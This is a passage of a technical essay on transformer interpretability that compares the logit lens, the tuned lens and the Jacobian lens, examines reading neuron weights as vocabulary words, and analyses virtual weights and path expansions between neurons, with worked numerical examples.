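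They conclude that the matrix is effectively the identity at these depths, and that the tuned lens's advantage there comes entirely from the bias vector, which is the same for every input. If the bias vector is ten times as long as the state, their sum points in nearly the same direction for every input. After normalization, the lens therefore gives nearly the same prediction every time, and the best single prediction is close to the overall frequency of each token. This makes it more likely that the common words in Gupta and colleagues' early readings came from the lens rather than the model.

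The standard training recipe could contribute to this result, because each translator starts at the identity and weight decay pulls it back there, though fairly weakly. In the original recipe, the learning rate falls linearly from 1.0 over 250 steps, with a weight decay of 0.001. Ignoring momentum, decay alone would shrink a learned departure from the identity by only about 12% over the whole run. Weight decay could still determine the result if the gradients from the data were small.

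The starting point probably matters more. If an early state contained nothing useful about the next token, the ideal matrix would be zero, since any other matrix would only add noise to the prediction. Training that didn't favor any starting point should therefore not produce a matrix near the identity. But once a long bias vector dominates the sum, the state contributes little, so changing the matrix has little benefit. Training can then stop near the identity whether or not the identity is the right map.

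Yom Din and colleagues' results on GPT-2 also suggest that early states contain information about the model's output that a constant prediction misses. Their regression had no bias term and did not start from the identity. Even from early layers, its predictions matched the full model's top token far more often than a constant prediction could. The bias-only result may therefore depend on the training recipe, the model, or both. Retraining the lens on Claude from a zero or random matrix would help separate these explanations.

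Early layers are furthest from the output, so their translators should have the most to undo if the stream went through a large change of basis. On Claude, these translators improve the predictions almost without using their matrices. William_S takes the lens's success as a sign of linear transformations between layers, but success in the first third of the network is no evidence of a linear map. It is also no evidence that the encodings match, because we can learn little about the model from a matrix that training has barely changed.

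The J-lens shows that the identity poorly describes what these layers do to small changes. In the first third of Claude, the J-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to those of both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the J-lens vectors lying in a low-dimensional subspace. Between roughly 38% and 58% of the depth, their cosine similarity with the logit lens vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7, and all three lenses converge in the last few layers.

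A cosine of 0.7 partly reflects the skip connections, so it does not mean that the later layers have learned to preserve 70% of anything. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of independently computed lenses, compared the trained model with a randomly initialized one by applying both models' Jacobians to the same fixed vectors. The results had a cosine of 0.509, which fell to 0.008 after subtracting the part that the skip connections copy unchanged.

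### Tests of the Jacobian lens on other models

The J-lens could do better than the logit lens because it measures effects on later positions, which has little to do with re-encoding. In the review's example, a text mentions Michael Jordan, and at "Jordan" a model retrieves facts such as "basketball" before the text shows which of them will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later, so the J-lens can find it where a next-token lens can't, even if both use the right encoding.

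Gurnee and colleagues tested versions of the J-lens that count only the effect at the current position. According to the review, these beat the logit lens only mildly, so most of the measured gain comes from including later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found, however, that even the single-position version seemed more useful in the late-middle layers. The J-lens's success is therefore only limited evidence that the logit lens fails because layers encode information differently.

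The review also describes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a J-lens computed from 25 texts. The translation and typing-error tests worked. The association scores looked poor, but relevant words still ranked well above others, and the reviewer counts this as a success. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

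On multi-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. The reviewer suspects the prompts were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" vector. Replacing "France" with "Japan" would then push the output from "Paris" toward "Tokyo" without a second step of reasoning. This explanation fits the Claude results less well, because swapping the intermediate concept worked better there than swapping the answer.

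An independent test on GPT-2 found no advantage for the J-lens. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2, and at 22 of 23 layers in the next size up. This is not very surprising, since the J-lens was also the worst next-token predictor on Claude, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which is more surprising. But the test did not measure how well the lenses recover intermediate concepts, so the main claim remains untested on GPT-2.

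Small mistakes in the calculation can also be hard to notice. Four wrong attempts to compute the Olmo lenses all produced plausible numbers. Taking a layer's input instead of its output, for example, gave vectors with a cosine of 0.96 to a published lens. Only a comparison with that published lens revealed the errors, and the corrected code matched it with a cosine of 0.998.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran a test on Gemma-3-4B-it that bears more directly on whether layers change basis. They gave this 34-layer model five worked examples followed by "France", which it completes with "Paris". They then tried to change the answer to "Tokyo" in two ways. A push adds the vector for "Tokyo" at the last token, scaled to the length of the state there. A swap replaces "France" with "Japan" at the country token and leaves the model to compute the capital.

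| Edit and task | Logit-lens vectors | J-lens vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Push, capitals: first layer with at least 90% success | 7 | 28 |
| Push, makers of products: first layer with at least 90% success | 6 | 30 |
| Swap, capitals: success at layer 20 | 2% | 73% |
| Swap, makers of products: success at layer 21 | 16% | 45% |

The push results are direct evidence against a change of basis across the whole stream. If the 27 layers after layer 7 rotated the stream, the output vector for "Tokyo" would arrive as a different vector and the model would produce a different word. Instead, the vector reaches the output through the skip connections almost unchanged. The push is large, so it may overpower processing that would alter a weaker signal, but a rotation would redirect a large vector just as much as a small one.

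The swap results show that the direction for producing the word "France" is still a poor guide to the direction that later layers use to reason about France. The average cosine between the logit-lens and J-lens vectors for the same word is 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. So the model can keep one set of coordinates, and even one direction for producing each word, while it uses a different direction to represent the concept for other purposes. A translator that maps the concept's direction to the word's direction would look like a change of basis, even though both directions can exist at the same layer.

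Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens and tuned lens as mainly decoding tools, with little use for interventions. Pushing along the logit lens's vectors is a clear exception, since it changes the output at far earlier layers than pushing along the J-lens's vectors does.

The J-lens also failed on some words. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped words in antonym and translation tasks, swaps using either lens's vectors worked at most 7% of the time. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word worked 80% to 88% of the time, so the state contained the necessary information. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked these words about 200th at their own tokens, and words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. They attribute this to the averaging. A country's name has similar effects in most contexts, while a word such as "flat" has many meanings whose effects partly cancel out.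 A blank or odd reading from the J-lens therefore does not show that a concept is absent.

### When anticipation matters

The tuned lens's poor results on images in *LatentLens* also suggest that it guesses the answer early, particularly when OLMo-7B is paired with the image encoder CLIP. With that pairing, the tuned lens did better in the early layers, but from layer 24 to layer 31 the share of interpretable positions fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. Averaged over all layers, the share was 34.3% with the logit lens and 25.2% with the tuned lens.

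The translators made the image content harder to read in late layers, which makes sense if they learned to replace it with a prediction of the next token. If they mainly corrected a change of basis, they should have made the content easier to read in late layers too. The translators followed the standard recipe, so that recipe does not always keep the tuned lens close to the logit lens.

In some studies the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses instead of the logit lens. The results did not change significantly on 100 yes-or-no questions held out from the lenses' training. The comparison used a single random seed and only some of the layers, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

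The choice matters more when researchers want to know how much computation an answer needs. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories about families. In an easy one, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so the model should say that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Harder stories required up to ten such steps. The study used the logit lens to find the layer at which each answer became readable.

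Curth and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it compensates for what later layers will do. They wanted to know how close each state already was to one the model could read the answer from. Family relationships became readable about two thirds of the way through the models. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. A tuned lens could have made all the answers appear earlier and hidden part of that difference. The logit lens can err in the opposite direction and miss an answer that the state already contains in a form the unembedding does not read.

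## Can a neuron's weights be read as words at any depth?

The unembedding can decode both residual-stream states and a neuron's weights. A researcher multiplies the neuron's output weights by the unembedding and looks at the highest-scoring words in the vocabulary. One GPT-2 neuron's top words include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", so the neuron seems to promote words about drinks when it is active. The method uses the same matrix at every layer, so if layers encode information differently, that matrix will suit some of them better than others.

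### Output weights

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, explained what the scores mean. Suppose a neuron has activation m and output weights v, and let u_t be the unembedding's vector for token t. Ignoring normalization, the neuron changes that token's logit by

m (u_t · v)

The score u_t · v is the same for every input, and only the activation m varies. If "tea" scores 2 and "car" scores 0, an activation of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "tea" against "car" by e, or about 2.7. A negative activation lowers those odds.

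Geva and colleagues then asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of ten random neurons per layer. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. In the 12-layer GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. The students found patterns at every depth, and the share of tokens that fitted one ranged from about 20% to 65% across GPT-2's layers.

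The random vectors are a control that shows how easily people find themes in lists of unrelated tokens. People still found patterns in many more of the real neurons' tokens, especially patterns of meaning, which covered about 25% of the tokens for GPT-2's neurons and 4% for the random vectors. There is also causal evidence for some of the lists, since strengthening ten neurons' contributions in GPT-2 made its generated text almost 50% less toxic.

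Neurons are not the only vectors in an MLP that a researcher can decode this way. A singular value decomposition writes the layer's output matrix as a sum

W_2 = Σ s_i a_i b_iᵀ

where each a_i is a direction in the stream, each b_i is a pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, and s_i is the matching singular value. Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied this decomposition to layer weights in 2022. According to Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, they often found interpretable directions that did not match any single neuron. The vectors a_i are always perpendicular to each other, so two concepts with overlapping directions may come out mixed. Decoding them also relies on the same vocabulary matrix as decoding neurons does.

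### The embedding-space view

Input weights need a different argument, because the model multiplies them with the stream instead of adding them to it. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, supplied one that covers every weight matrix in the network. Let E be the embedding matrix with one column per token, and let E′ be a right inverse of E, which means that EE′ is the identity matrix. Inserting EE′ into the dot product of a state x and input weights w changes nothing:

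x · w = xᵀ(EE′)w = (Eᵀx) · (E′w)

Eᵀx gives the state's score for each token, which is the logit lens without normalization. E′w gives the neuron's weight on each token. The neuron's response is now the sum of score times weight over the vocabulary, and the tokens with the largest weights form a word list.

Attention works similarly. Each head has a matrix W_QK that determines how strongly a position with state x attends to a position with state y. Inserting EE′ on both sides gives

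xᵀ W_QK y = (Eᵀx)ᵀ (E′ W_QK E′ᵀ) (Eᵀy)

The matrix in the middle has an entry for every pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion per head in GPT-2. A second matrix of the same size shows which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token.

E has many right inverses. The natural choice is the pseudo-inverse, but Dar and colleagues use the transpose Eᵀ, which is not an exact right inverse. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary is "cat" (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "pet" (1, 1). If a neuron's input weights are (1, 0) and the stream's state is (3, 1), their true dot product is 3.

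| Token | State's score | Neuron's weight, pseudo-inverse | Neuron's weight, transpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| pet | 4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Sum of score × weight | | 3 | 7 |

Of the two, only the pseudo-inverse gives the right total. But nobody reads all 50,257 entries of a real list, so the method also has to work with only the largest ones. Dar and colleagues tested this on 300 random vectors by comparing true dot products with those computed from only the top 1,000 tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. The transpose also did better on neuron output weights when they kept 10 to 500 tokens, although the pseudo-inverse did better at much larger cutoffs.

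The transpose shows how strongly the neuron would respond to each token's vector. In the example, "cat" and "pet" tie because the neuron responds to both equally.

The derivation leaves out biases and LayerNorm. LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scales can change a vector's direction as well as its length, so the derivation's assumption that normalization changes only length is only partly true. Scales of 1 and 3, for example, would turn (1, 1) into (1, 3). Researchers can correct for the scales by moving them into the input weights, as SliceGPT does. A missing bias is harder to see in a word list. A neuron with a large negative bias may stay inactive on most inputs that contain its top words.

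A more basic limitation is that the derivation doesn't show that the words mean anything at a given layer. The algebra holds at every layer because EE′ is the identity for any E of full rank, even one filled with random numbers. Reading the weights as words therefore requires a separate assumption, that Eᵀx meaningfully describes the state at each layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this assumption of a shared vector space as the primary limitation of projecting onto the vocabulary.

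### Evidence from GPT-2 and BERT

Dar and colleagues supported the assumption mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 384 attention heads. They chose some heads by hand and listed the 50 token pairs with the largest entries. A head in layer 21 pairs fragments with surnames, such as "Hug" with "Hughes". One in layer 20 pairs prepositions with nouns that follow them, such as "on" with "behalf". These tables are too orderly to be accidental, but both heads are near the top of the network, where the vocabulary matrix should fit best.

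They also ran the model on 60 movie reviews from IMDB, and compared the top 100 tokens of each layer's state with those of the weights most active in producing it. Throughout the network, the lists overlapped more than they did for randomly chosen states. This is weaker support than it seems, because related vectors would have overlapping lists under almost any projection, including a random one. The weights and the state are related because the state contains the output weights the layer has just added, and input weights are most active when they point in a direction similar to the state's.

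Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative, then decoded the change in each weight vector. Changes in the input weights often decoded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes in the output weights did not, possibly because a new classifier had replaced the unembedding during fine-tuning, so the layers no longer had to write vectors that promoted the right words.

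The comparison of separately trained models is more convincing, because two such models share no coordinates except through their vocabulary. Dar and colleagues took pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. They projected each model's weights onto the vocabulary with that model's own embedding matrix, then measured the correlations between the projected vectors. An algorithm that matched layers one to one by average correlation usually paired each layer with the layer at the same depth in the other model. Without the projection, the matching looked random.

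Each layer's weights must therefore relate to the token vectors in a way that training reproduces, because the match would have failed if every model had rotated its middle layers arbitrarily. However, layers could match even if the top words don't describe what a neuron does. For example, a stable tendency to favor rare tokens at one depth could also contribute to the match.

In the last experiment, Dar and colleagues projected states from GPT-2 medium onto the vocabulary, used a pseudo-inverse to convert them to the smaller GPT-2's coordinates, and passed them to that model's three fine-tuned layers. Without further training, the combined model classified IMDB reviews with about 70% accuracy for 3 of 11 random seeds (the paper's "30% of the cases"), and only with states from the top layers. The other eight seeds did no better than the 50% expected by chance. The result shows that some information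 about sentiment can pass through the vocabulary, but it does not support using the same matrix in early or middle layers.

### Where the vocabulary matrix should fit

The word list for a neuron's output weights has an exact meaning at any depth. The neuron's direct contribution to each logit, through the skip connections, is its activation times the token's score, adjusted for the final normalization. In the last layer, this is the neuron's whole effect on the prediction. A neuron in layer 2 also affects every layer above it, and that indirect effect may be much larger. If it marks a text as French by writing a vector that activates dozens of later neurons, which then promote French words, its own word list might look like noise.

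Whether a neuron's input weights can be read as words depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. A neuron in a late layer that reads a partly formed prediction may respond to vectors close to those in the unembedding. In the middle of the network, the direction that represents a concept can differ from the one that produces its word, as Zahedi and colleagues found in Gemma 3. Decoding a middle-layer neuron's input weights with the unembedding could therefore fail to show "France" even if the neuron reliably detects the concept.

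The words also depend on which matrix is used to read the weights. Gemma 2, like GPT-2, has tied embeddings (one matrix for both input and output), while Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices. When the matrices are separate, the unembedding is the right one for the direct effect of output weights, but the input embedding is a better guide to what neurons in the first layers read. With tied embeddings there is no choice to make, but the words are ambiguous. If "Paris" tops the list for an early neuron's input weights, the neuron may detect that the current token is "Paris", while a late neuron with the same list may detect that "Paris" is a likely next token. Tying also doesn't ensure that middle layers use either meaning.

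### Tests at different depths

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, measured how concentrated the word lists are. They used kurtosis, which for scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens have extreme scores. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, it would be about 995. In OLMo 2 7B, the median kurtosis of output weights started near zero and rose sharply early in training. By the end, it was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Other model families showed a similar pattern. Training therefore aligns many neurons with the vocabulary, but less so in early layers.

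A neuron may serve several purposes, and its list of top tokens would then mix tokens related to each. The paper's method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to the neuron's weights that have high kurtosis. After finding one, it hides that direction's top tokens and searches again, up to 50 times. A language model then describes each direction from its top tokens and from texts whose states align with it.

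Avrahamy and colleagues tested these descriptions on input weights. They counted a description as faithful if sentences written to match it activated the neuron significantly more than neutral sentences did. They measured completeness by how often a judge, given a text that activates the neuron, picked the right description out of five.

| Model | Layer | Faithful descriptions | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
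| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, tied) | 2 | 47% | 41% |
| | 4 | 46% | 56% |
| | 8 | 45% | 44% |
| | 18 | 46% | 60% |
| | 24 | 43% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers, untied) | 4 | 50% | 41% |
| | 8 | 49% | 36% |
| | 18 | 71% | 55% |
| | 22 | 58% | 49% |
| Chance | | 20–25% | 20% |

Faithfulness hardly changes with depth in Gemma, but in Llama it is clearly higher in the two later layers. This would be expected if tying helped early layers, but the models differ in many other ways, and comparing one tied and one untied model is not enough to isolate the cause. The example texts may also contribute to the early-layer results, since finding them requires no vocabulary matrix.

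Plain word lists did badly on the same tests. Avrahamy and colleagues took the top 50 tokens of a neuron's input weights as one description, the next 50 as another, and so on. For 20 neurons from layers 4 and 18 of Gemma, only 10% of these descriptions were faithful, and completeness was 4%, well below chance. The words that ROTATE found had a median rank of about 122,000 out of 256,000 in the plain list, close to what randomly chosen words would have. Even at a layer where projection works fairly well, the top of the plain list can be a poor guide to what activates a neuron.

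*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured what whole layers write instead. It ran ordinary text through five 12-layer models with tied embeddings, decoded the output of each MLP and attention block into token scores, and measured the angle between those scores and the model's final logits. Attention outputs stayed at 75° to 96° at every layer. MLP outputs were at about 85° for most of the network and turned toward the prediction only in the last four layers, reaching about 55°.

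An unembedding of full rank discards no direction completely, so Oskin goes too far in describing the perpendicular outputs as lying in directions that the unembedding discards. An MLP output that promoted the names of several drinks would be readable, yet it could be nearly perpendicular to the final logits if the next word was "the". The angles show that early and middle layers write little that directly favors the final answer, but not that their weights have no readable words.

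### Comparing a neuron's input and output weights

Computing the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights requires neither a vocabulary matrix nor a map between distant layers, because the neuron reads and writes at the same layer. A cosine near 1 means that the neuron strengthens the direction it detects, and a cosine near −1 means that it weakens that direction.

Gerstner and Schütze computed these cosines for 12 models whose neurons have a gate vector and an up vector. The median cosine between up and output weights was positive in the early and middle layers of every model and negative at the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine between a neuron's output weights and at least one of its two input vectors was above 0.5 or below −0.5 for about a quarter of all neurons, and for about half of those in layers 7 to 11. Random vectors of the same dimension typically have a cosine of about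 ±0.02.

Many neurons therefore write in roughly the direction they read. The cosines are rarely close to 1, so these neurons usually also add something new. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write something closer to "Dublin". The trend with depth may not hold for older designs, since previous work on GPT-2 found neurons that weaken what they detect mostly in the earlier layers.

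These cosines also affect how to interpret some of the embedding-space evidence. Dar and colleagues found that a neuron's input and output weights share more top tokens than randomly paired weights do. If the two vectors point in similar directions, their lists of top tokens will tend to be similar whether or not the words are meaningful.

Similar lists do not imply similar weights, either. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to detect the same word. This is possible because a token's vector can lie between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Such a neuron is strongly active only when both vectors detect the word, which makes it more selective.

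### When the words are unreadable

A readable list of words from a neuron's output weights is good evidence of which words the neuron directly promotes. It doesn't show when the neuron is active or whether its direct effect matters more than its indirect effects. An unreadable list is harder to interpret because drift is only one of several possible causes.

Some components are useful in ways that have little to do with particular words. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that regulate the model's confidence and others that process token positions, and acknowledge that their method will miss both. Oskin argues that attention works better when its output stays away from the vocabulary directions that produce the prediction, because averaging predictions across positions would blur them. Turning attention's value vectors 10° toward those directions did 64 times as much damage as a random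 10° turn. When each position kept its own vector instead of averaging, the two turns did almost equal damage.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), a second study by the same author, treats what a unit detects separately from whether its output has a name. In its 12-layer model, each MLP unit combines two signals between 0 and 1. About 78% of these signals were clear detectors, meaning they were close to 0 or 1 most of the time and responded to the input. But only 39% of the units had output weights that the plain unembedding decoded to a recognizable category of words. This rose to 65% when units could also count as readable after a learned correction for their layer. Some of that rise is automatic, because each unit had two chances to count, but one middle layer went from 15% to 73%, which suggests a real mismatch with the unembedding there.

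The final layer had the opposite problem. Only about 10% of its units were readable, even though its learned correction was close to the identity. No later layer can re-encode what these units write, so drift cannot explain the result. Oskin attributes it to fine adjustments spread over many tokens. The evidence comes from one unusual model with a single random seed, but it clearly shows that units can be unreadable as words even when the vocabulary matrix fits.

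## What do virtual weights between distant neurons measure?

A researcher can also describe a neuron by the other neurons it affects, which requires no vocabulary matrix. Elhage and colleagues proposed doing this with virtual weights. In a simple layered network, a weight connects a neuron to a neuron in the next layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries a neuron's output to every later layer, so an implicit weight connects any two neurons at different depths. It is the product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights:

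V = w_in · w_out

Suppose the early neuron has output weights (2, −1, −1) and the later one has input weights (1, 1, 0). Their virtual weight is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. If the early neuron's activation is 4, it adds (8, −4, −4) to the stream. Ignoring normalization, this adds 4 to the later neuron's input, the sum that goes into its nonlinearity. Whether the later neuron's activation changes depends on the rest of that sum. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input rises from −10 to −6 still outputs zero.

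In a SwiGLU model, each pair of neurons has two virtual weights, one for the later neuron's gate vector and one for its up vector. The model multiplies the gate and up results, so neither weight alone determines whether the later neuron's activation rises or falls.

### Connection weights in GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in the largest GPT-2. They also published lists of the earlier and later neurons with the strongest positive and negative connections to each neuron. The documentation for their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, defines a connection as the virtual weight with one addition. It multiplies each coordinate by the learned scale g that LayerNorm applies before the later neuron:

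V = Σ w_in,c × g_c × w_out,c

With scales of 1, 3 and 1, the example above becomes 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, so leaving out the scales can reverse the sign. The formula also omits LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean across coordinates. That makes no difference here because the early neuron's output weights average to zero, but in general a researcher should subtract the mean of those weights first.

The largest GPT-2 has about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, so a list of the strongest connections covers only a tiny share of them. Bills and colleagues built an interface for browsing the connections, and they credit Cammarata with finding "interesting neuron-neuron connections". This is anecdotal evidence that some of the products are meaningful. Their explanation scores don't add to this evidence, because they measure how closely the activations GPT-4 simulated from an explanation match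 a neuron's real activations, not whether a strong connection to another neuron matters.

### Adding up the paths between two neurons

To see what a virtual weight leaves out, consider a small change in the early neuron's activation and follow it upward. Let J_k be the Jacobian of layer k's update F_k. The layer adds its update to the stream, so it turns a small change v into v + J_k v, or (I + J_k)v. If layers 1 and 2 lie between the two neurons, the change in the later neuron's input per unit of the early neuron's activation is

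total effect = w_in · (I + J_2)(I + J_1) w_out

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

total effect = w_in · w_out + w_in · J_1 w_out + w_in · J_2 w_out + w_in · J_2 J_1 w_out

Each term is one path from the early neuron to the later one, and the first term is the virtual weight. For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, the early neuron writes (1, 0), and the later neuron has input weights (1, 2). Layer 1 adds the first coordinate to the second. Layer 2 cancels the first coordinate and increases the second by half.

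| Path | Vector that arrives | Effect on the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connections only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Through layer 1 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Through layer 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Through layer 1, then layer 2 | (0, 0.5) | 1 |
| Total | (0, 1.5) | 3 |

The virtual weight of 1 correctly measures the direct effect, which is only a third of the total effect. With other layers in between, the total could as easily be zero or negative.

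With n layers in between, there are 2^n paths, and only one is direct. Even neurons in adjacent layers have an indirect path, since the later layer's attention runs before its MLP. If we count attention and MLPs separately, 53 blocks lie between a neuron in layer 3 and one in layer 30, which gives about nine quadrillion paths. Most of these presumably contribute almost nothing, but the virtual weight measures only the direct path.

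*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) shows that a network whose layers are all linear is exactly a sum of such paths. A real transformer's layers are nonlinear, so splitting its full computation into paths leaves a remainder. The expansion above avoids this by considering only an extremely small change, for which the product of Jacobians is exact. But each J_k depends on the state of the stream, so the indirect terms change from one text to the next and only approximate the effect of a large change. With LayerNorm's scale held fixed, the direct term's virtual weight is exact on every text and for a change of any size, because the skip connections pass on every vector unchanged.

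Virtual weights also apply only within a single token position. If an early neuron at "France" affects a later neuron at "is", attention must have carried the information between the two positions, since skip connections only pass information along within one position.

### Does drift make virtual weights invalid?

Virtual weights are a valid measure of direct effects between distant neurons even if layers encode information differently, because all layers share coordinates. William_S's concern about the tuned lens was partly that such differences seem to make it wrong to multiply weights from distant layers. But anything that other layers write to cancel or re-encode the early neuron's vector belongs to other paths, as in the earlier example of a block that rotates the stream.

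The objection succeeds if someone treats the virtual weight as the whole connection between two neurons. In the earlier example, layer 12 replaced layer 5's plural marker u with u′. If u and u′ are perpendicular, the virtual weight between a layer 5 neuron that writes u and a layer 30 neuron that reads u′ is zero, even though the later neuron depends on the earlier one through layer 12.

It also succeeds against treating a large virtual weight as a sign that two neurons deal with the same concept. If later layers reuse the direction u to mark the past tense, a neuron that detects the past tense will have a large virtual weight from the plural neuron. The direct effect is real, and layer 12 may have to subtract u to cancel it. But anyone who used the virtual weight to label the later neuron would wrongly conclude that it detects plurals.

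*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on how much indirect paths matter. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using many units called features. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and only about a hundred are active at each token. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a given text, they calculated every feature's direct effect on the final logits and its total influence through all paths. They then removed each feature and measured how much the original model's output changed.

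On 20 prompts, total influence predicted the change better than the direct effect did, and both predicted it better than the size of the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the total influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. The direct effects here are broader than virtual weights because they include what attention carries to other positions.

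Indirect paths are probably more important for ordinary neurons than for cross-layer transcoder features, because a feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of intermediate steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version needed only features in layer 1. In a real model, an early neuron may affect a distant one mainly through intermediate neurons that keep strengthening the same direction. A small virtual weight between the two would be correct but would greatly understate how strongly they are connected.

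### Normalization and overwriting

LayerNorm divides the stream by its standard deviation before the later neuron receives it, so the same virtual weight has a smaller effect where the standard deviation is larger. Ameisen and colleagues note that the length of the stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in many models. If the standard deviation is 1 at layer 5 and 10 at layer 30, an early neuron with an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 1 to a neuron in each layer adds 4 to the input of the layer 5 neuron but only 0.4 to that of the layer 30 neuron. All contributions to one neuron on one text share the same divisor, so it is safer to compare virtual weights into a single neuron than virtual weights into neurons at different depths.

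Holding the scale fixed also ignores the early neuron's own effect on it. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) without the early neuron's contribution, which is (1, 0). RMSNorm turns (3, 0) and (4, 0) into the same vector, so switching the neuron on doesn't directly affect any later neuron. But a later neuron with input weights (1, 0) still has a virtual weight of 1 from it. This weight correctly reflects that the early neuron supplies a quarter of the later neuron's input, but it doesn't measure how much that input would change if the early neuron were silent.

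Ameisen and colleagues mention a conjecture that growth in the residual stream helps the model make room for new information. Later layers can write larger vectors instead of deleting old ones, and normalization then shrinks the old vectors' share. Old information stays easy to read only if something keeps strengthening it, which may be why the transcoders found chains such as the one for Copenhagen.

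Layers can also delete a vector by writing its negative, as layer 2 does in the table. The virtual weight is still the correct direct term, but another path cancels that term. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Such neurons would weaken a direction on most texts. They would almost always write in another direction too, because the cosine between a neuron's two vectors seldom goes below about −0.8. At that value, the neuron writes 0.6 units in a perpendicular direction for every 0.8 units it subtracts from the direction it reads.

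Some attention heads may also delete information. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mostly to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read there. They add that this deletion may happen only in some contexts. If so, a vector from layer 3 could reach layer 30 intact on one text and be deleted on another, even though the virtual weight is the same for both.

### Interference

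A large virtual weight may connect two neurons that are never active on the same token, in which case it gives the exact size of a direct effect that never occurs. Such interference is hard to avoid when so many neurons share so few coordinates. In a stream with 1,600 coordinates, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.025. But if we compare one random vector with 300,000 others, roughly the number of neurons in the largest GPT-2, the highest cosine will be about 0.11. A list of a neuron's strongest connections therefore picks out these chance alignments along with any connections that training produced.

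Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with their transcoder's features, which number in the millions. They listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming a game. A few of the connected features made sense, including one for ultimate frisbee, but many had no clear relation to games. In a sample of 1,000 features, many of the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Some of these pairs might be active together on rarer text, so this is only suggestive evidence of interference.

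Their remedy is to combine each virtual weight with activation statistics. If a_i and a_j are the activations of the earlier and later feature, and E means an average over many tokens, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = V × E[ a_i, counted only when a_j > 0 ]

This is the average direct contribution of the first feature to the second, counting only tokens where the second is active. Weakly active features are often hard to interpret, so a second version, target-weighted ERA or TWERA, gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active:

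TWERA = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Suppose an early feature connects to three later features, A, B and C. The early feature is never active at the same time as A. B has an activation of 1 on 20% of tokens, and the early feature has an activation of 4 on half of those tokens. C has an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens, and the early feature has an activation of 20 on all of them.

| Later feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
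|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |
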